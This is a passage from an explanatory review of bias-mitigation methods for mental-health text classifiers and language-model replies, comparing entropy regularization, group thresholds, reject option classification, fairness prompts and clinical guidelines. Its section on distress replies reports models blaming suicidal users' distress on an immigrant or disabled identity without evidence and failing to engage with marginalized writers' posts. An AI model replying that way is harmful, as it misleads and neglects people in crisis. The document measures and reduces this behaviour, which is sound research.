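Entropy is low when the weights are concentrated on a few words. For a text of four words, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four weights of 0.25 have the maximum, 1.39. (The researchers first average and rescale the weights, which makes the differences smaller.) A word with low entropy takes little from its context, and Attanasio and colleagues argue that a classifier is most likely to overreact to such words. They therefore train the classifier to minimize

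L = L_classification − α × Σ H,

where the sum adds up the average entropy in each layer of the model and α sets the strength. This pushes the model to use more of the surrounding text for every word.

This intervention was tested on misogyny and hate speech, not on mental-health text. The tests measured bias with average BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless sentences with an identity term score too high. For misogyny in English, it rose from 0.67 to 0.75, and F1 on real tweets also rose slightly. In Italian, BPSN AUC stayed near 0.5, which is chance. On a third dataset, in which 88% of the tweets were hateful, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71, but the published F1 scores imply that the classifier labeled nearly every test sentence hateful.

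Entropy regularization has the advantage of not needing a list of identity terms. The list-based method it was compared with reduces the influence only of the terms a developer names. That method's average subgroup AUC for English misogyny was 0.78 with the full list but 0.69 with some terms missing, slightly below the 0.71 of an uncorrected BERT. Entropy regularization reached 0.80.

Training a classifier to spread its attention across a post could plausibly help with severity too, because distress often shows throughout a post. But sometimes a few words should determine the prediction, such as a mention of pills at the end of a long post about work, and a classifier trained this way might give them too little weight. A developer would have to check that it doesn't miss more "attempt" posts.

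The method also lets Attanasio and colleagues list the words with the lowest entropy, which might reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for, like the horoscopes and fan accounts in the Twitter depression data.

### Correcting decisions after training

A developer who can't retrain a classifier can still set a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier 12-post AUC example, with a single threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged two harmless posts that contained an identity term. If the threshold were 0.82 for posts with the term and stayed at 0.5 for the others, the classifier would make no errors.

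Setting a higher alert threshold for posts that mention being gay means that two posts with the same score can be treated differently. For example, a post that scores 0.70 would trigger an alert only if it didn't mention being gay. This is fair only if the mention inflates scores by a similar amount in every post. Otherwise, some gay writers in distress will no longer trigger an alert.

Separate thresholds also can't help a classifier that ranks a group's members poorly. The Facebook models that Rai and colleagues trained barely predicted depression in Black participants. Lowering the threshold for that group would catch more depressed people, but only by flagging many more people without depression.

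Sogancioglu, Mosteiro and colleagues tested a more cautious variant, called reject option classification. It leaves confident predictions alone and adjusts the decision only for scores near the threshold. It did better than their other four methods on both error rates:

| | Violence: before | Violence: after | Depression: before | Depression: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of true positive rates | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
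| Ratio of false positive rates | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The researchers still rejected it for both tasks, because it lowered F1 and the clinicians had opposed trading performance for fairness. That seems too strict, since the clinicians objected to the trade in general and weren't judging whether a large reduction in unequal false alarms is worth a 0.02 loss in F1.

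For depression, the researchers instead recommended swapped copies or neutralizing. Both methods make predictions independent of the gendered words on the researchers' list, but clinicians preferred this requirement least often, and neither method significantly improved results on the one they preferred most.

The most drastic option Solans Noguero and colleagues tested was a separate classifier for each gender. For violence, it made false positive rates more equal without lowering F1. For depression, F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and 35% of predictions changed when the researchers swapped the gendered words. In the anorexia data, separate classifiers widened the gap between genders. The researchers add that separate models may legally count as discrimination in several countries. That objection could also apply to separate thresholds. They also tried calibrated equalized odds, a standard correction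 of the outputs, but it changed none of the published error rates, accuracies or F1 scores for either gender.

All these corrections, except thresholds based on words in the post, require knowing each person's group. A hospital usually records a patient's sex, but a social media platform may have to guess it, and a wrong guess leads to the wrong threshold. The developer also needs enough people in each group to choose a threshold. *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (2024) excludes people who identified as nonbinary or Hispanic from its analysis because so few took part, and a correction tuned on such data would not help them.

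### Instructing a language model to be fair

Changing a prompt takes almost no effort and requires no data on people's group membership. Junias and colleagues compared three prompts for detecting depression in interview transcripts with GPT-4o-mini. The first only asked for a yes-or-no label. The second also listed signs of depression in language, such as frequent use of "I" and negative emotion words. The third added instructions to treat people equally regardless of race, gender and other characteristics, and to avoid stereotypes. Each prompt included one, three or five labelled interviews as examples.

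With one example, the fairness instruction narrowed the gap in true positive rates between men and women. Junias and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant with the first two prompts but not with the third. The change is modest, since the gap with the first prompt was only seven percentage points. Adding more examples also narrowed the gap, but with the first prompt this was partly because fewer of the depressed women were detected.

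Neither the prompts nor the extra examples effectively reduced the differences by race. An instruction to be fair can't correct a list of symptoms that fits one group better than another. The second and third prompts may even have increased the differences, because they included an instruction to consider first-person pronouns, which Rai and colleagues found correlate with depression in White people but not in Black people.

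Detailed clinical guidelines had a much larger effect in Goel and colleagues' test of how models respond to distress. They wrote the guidelines with a clinician on their team. The model first has to assign the post silently to one of three levels:

- **Crisis:** thoughts of suicide, a plan, intent or a past attempt, or a combination of feeling like a burden, feeling alone and having less fear of death or pain.
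- **Elevated:** hopelessness, or at least two of those three feelings.
- **Standard:** anything else.

Each level has its own instructions. In a crisis, the model should express concern, acknowledge the distress, point to emergency services and the 988 crisis line, encourage contact with a trusted person and ask whether the writer is safe. It must not give general advice or suggest coping exercises, and it should keep the reply under about 150 words.

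The table shows how often the six models blamed the distress on a marginalized identity without evidence in the post, first with only an instruction to be helpful and empathetic, then with the guidelines.

| | Plain instruction | Clinical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal posts, all models | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Self-harm posts, all models | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Suicidal posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash, "I'm an immigrant." | 14.4% | 0.3% |
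| Suicidal posts, Qwen3.5-9B, "I'm an immigrant." | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| Suicidal posts, Qwen3.5-9B, "I'm disabled." | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The replies also became safer in other ways. Between 93% and 100% of them included a crisis resource. Between 1% and 5% had at least one of 29 listed problems, such as inaccurate information, down from as much as 61% in one model. The share of suicidal posts from marginalized writers that Llama-3.1-8B failed to engage with fell from 13.5% to 0.3%.

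The guidelines don't mention identity. They probably worked because a short reply with a fixed structure leaves little room to speculate about causes. This would explain why the models also engaged less with identity in general, which is a drawback. With the plain instruction, about 10% of replies to suicidal posts from marginalized writers offered a resource for their group. Under the guidelines, these writers are probably more likely to receive only the general crisis line.

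Goel and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a more selective approach in which a model may acknowledge an identity and ask whether it matters, but may not claim that it caused the distress. Their guidelines also bar the model from stating its risk level, so the replies don't show whether stating an identity changed that level. The reduction concerns how models explain distress, so a developer who wants less biased severity scores can't assume that the same prompt would help.

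### How the methods compare

The choice of intervention depends first on which problem a classifier has. Training on copies of texts with identity terms swapped can stop it from reacting to those terms, but does little for people whose depression it fails to recognize. To help them, a developer needs data on group membership and usually more data from the group itself.

| Method | What the developer needs | Evidence | Cost |
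|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Group of each person in the training data | Twitter: F1 for men of color rose by 0.03 to 0.11 | F1 for the other groups fell by 0.04 to 0.15 |
| Reweighting | Group of each person in the training data | Clinical notes: more equal errors for violence, no clear effect for depression | No loss of F1 in the notes, but possibly more missed anorexia in women on Twitter |
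| Swapped copies | List of terms | Hospital notes: swapping gendered words changed at most 3% of predictions | Mixed effect on F1, and hard to apply to people's own posts |
| Neutralizing | List of terms, applied to every new text | Clinical notes: works on listed words, but can backfire if applied only in training | Loss of possibly relevant information |
| Removing uninformative sentences | No group data | Children's notes: about 3 points fewer girls missed, possibly by chance | About 7 points more healthy boys flagged |
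| Worst-group or fairness-regularized loss | Group of each person in the training data | Interviews: smaller gaps, but very few depressed people in some groups | Lower accuracy with the fairness-regularized loss |
| Entropy regularization | No list or group data | Misogyny and hate speech: less bias in two of three datasets | Might weaken the influence of short, explicit signs of risk |
| Reject option classification | Group of each person assessed | Clinical notes: more equal error rates for violence, and more equal false alarms for depression | F1 fell by 0.02 |
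| Fairness instruction | No group data | Interviews: slightly smaller gender gap, no effective reduction by race | Little direct cost, but may give false reassurance |
| Clinical guidelines | Clinicians' time | Replies to distressed posts: far fewer unsupported claims about identity | Less engagement with identity |
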